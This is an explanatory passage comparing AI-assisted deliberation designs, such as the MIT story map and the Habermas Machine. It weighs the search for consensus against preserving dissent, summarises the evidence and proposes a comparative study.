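An AI can also help people talk without joining the conversation. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in an online political argument an assistant that suggested ways to word their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy, which resembles the MIT results on respect.

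### Should a platform look for agreement?

People who favour common statements can argue that sharing stories does not resolve the conflict. A city can set only one minimum wage. After using the MIT map, Ruth and Daniel may respect each other more, but they are as far apart as before and one of them still loses. Tessler and colleagues start from the view that people need agreement to act together. Revising a proposal might also mean fewer people lose, whereas the map is only meant to make losing easier. Several MIT participants asked to be able to change what they were voting on.

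The opposing view is that a search for agreement can hide dissent, especially if it begins early. Ruth and Daniel might both accept a statement that "full-time workers should earn a decent living and small firms should have time to adjust" but still disagree about $30. If the council then presented the statement as the public's view and chose $30, the record would omit Ruth's objection. Tessler and colleagues themselves warn that a machine seeking a very large group's endorsement could produce short, bland statements.

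Sætra adds that disagreement and emotion help people see what others value, so a process that avoids friction may lose this benefit. The philosophical case for consensus is also weaker than the name "Habermas Machine" suggests. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas did not think people should organise deliberation around reaching consensus.

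The experiments support each side in part. Participants who used the Habermas Machine changed their own positions as well as approving a text, so the agreement wasn't only a matter of wording. Minorities grew in 20% to 26% of discussions, but majorities grew more often, in 29% to 32%. The surveys came immediately after the discussions, so nobody knows whether the agreement lasted. The MIT map increased respect, but there was no sign that it made a decision easier to reach.

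A common statement can also show disagreement, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that designers could instruct the Habermas Machine to highlight it. For example, the machine might write that the group wants yearly reviews but is split over $30, and give each side's main reason. Political theorists have a related idea called meta-consensus, which *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) traces to Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek. People reach it when they still want different outcomes but agree on something about the dispute itself, such as that the other side's concerns are legitimate.

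The better approach probably depends on how much of the decision is still open. While a city is drafting its wage policy, residents can use a common statement to find a compromise. Once the vote is a simple yes or no, the wording is fixed, and the losers need to know why others disagreed with them.

### What can be compared

| Design | What participants see of one another | What the software does | Main evidence |
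|---|---|---|---|
| MIT story map | Recorded experiences and predicted support | Interviews people, selects passages, predicts support | More trust and respect, little change in positions |
| Opinion maps | Short comments or votes | Groups people with similar answers | More respect for comments in Opinion Space |
| Habermas Machine | A text that combines their views | Drafts and revises the text | Positions move closer together |
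| Stanford's platform | Faces, voices and direct replies | Manages turns and topics | Changes of opinion similar to those in person |

None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to hear stories, others to revise a common statement and others to hold a live discussion. The closest comparison is between using the Habermas Machine and only reading other people's opinions. But those opinions were short written arguments, and the researchers measured agreement, not respect.

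Effect sizes can't settle the question either, because each team used a different comparison. The MIT team compared its map with a nearly blank page. The Finnish researchers compared three full versions of deliberation and found little difference between them, which doesn't mean that any of the three worked poorly.

People who read others' opinions in the British experiment didn't move closer together, and people who heard others' stories at MIT hardly changed their positions. People did change their positions when they also had a text to revise, or had briefing materials, experts and time to talk. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, a weekend of discussion still affected how much weight people gave an issue a year later. So a city that wants residents to reach a compromise shouldn't expect stories alone to produce one.

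It is less clear that stories are the best way to build respect. The Habermas Machine may also have increased respect among its participants, but researchers didn't measure this. Live discussion might increase respect more, since people can respond to one another. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to the three designs, give them all the same proposal and briefing, and ask the same questions about respect, acceptance and knowledge. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two designs would take about 175 people in each, and somewhat more for designs in which group members influence one another.

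The designs can also work together. *Beyond Moderation* describes an online discussion in which an AI writes possible consensus statements and participants vote on them during the discussion. A city could add recorded stories at the start, so that when Daniel reads a draft with an exemption for small firms, he already knows whose problem it is meant to solve.
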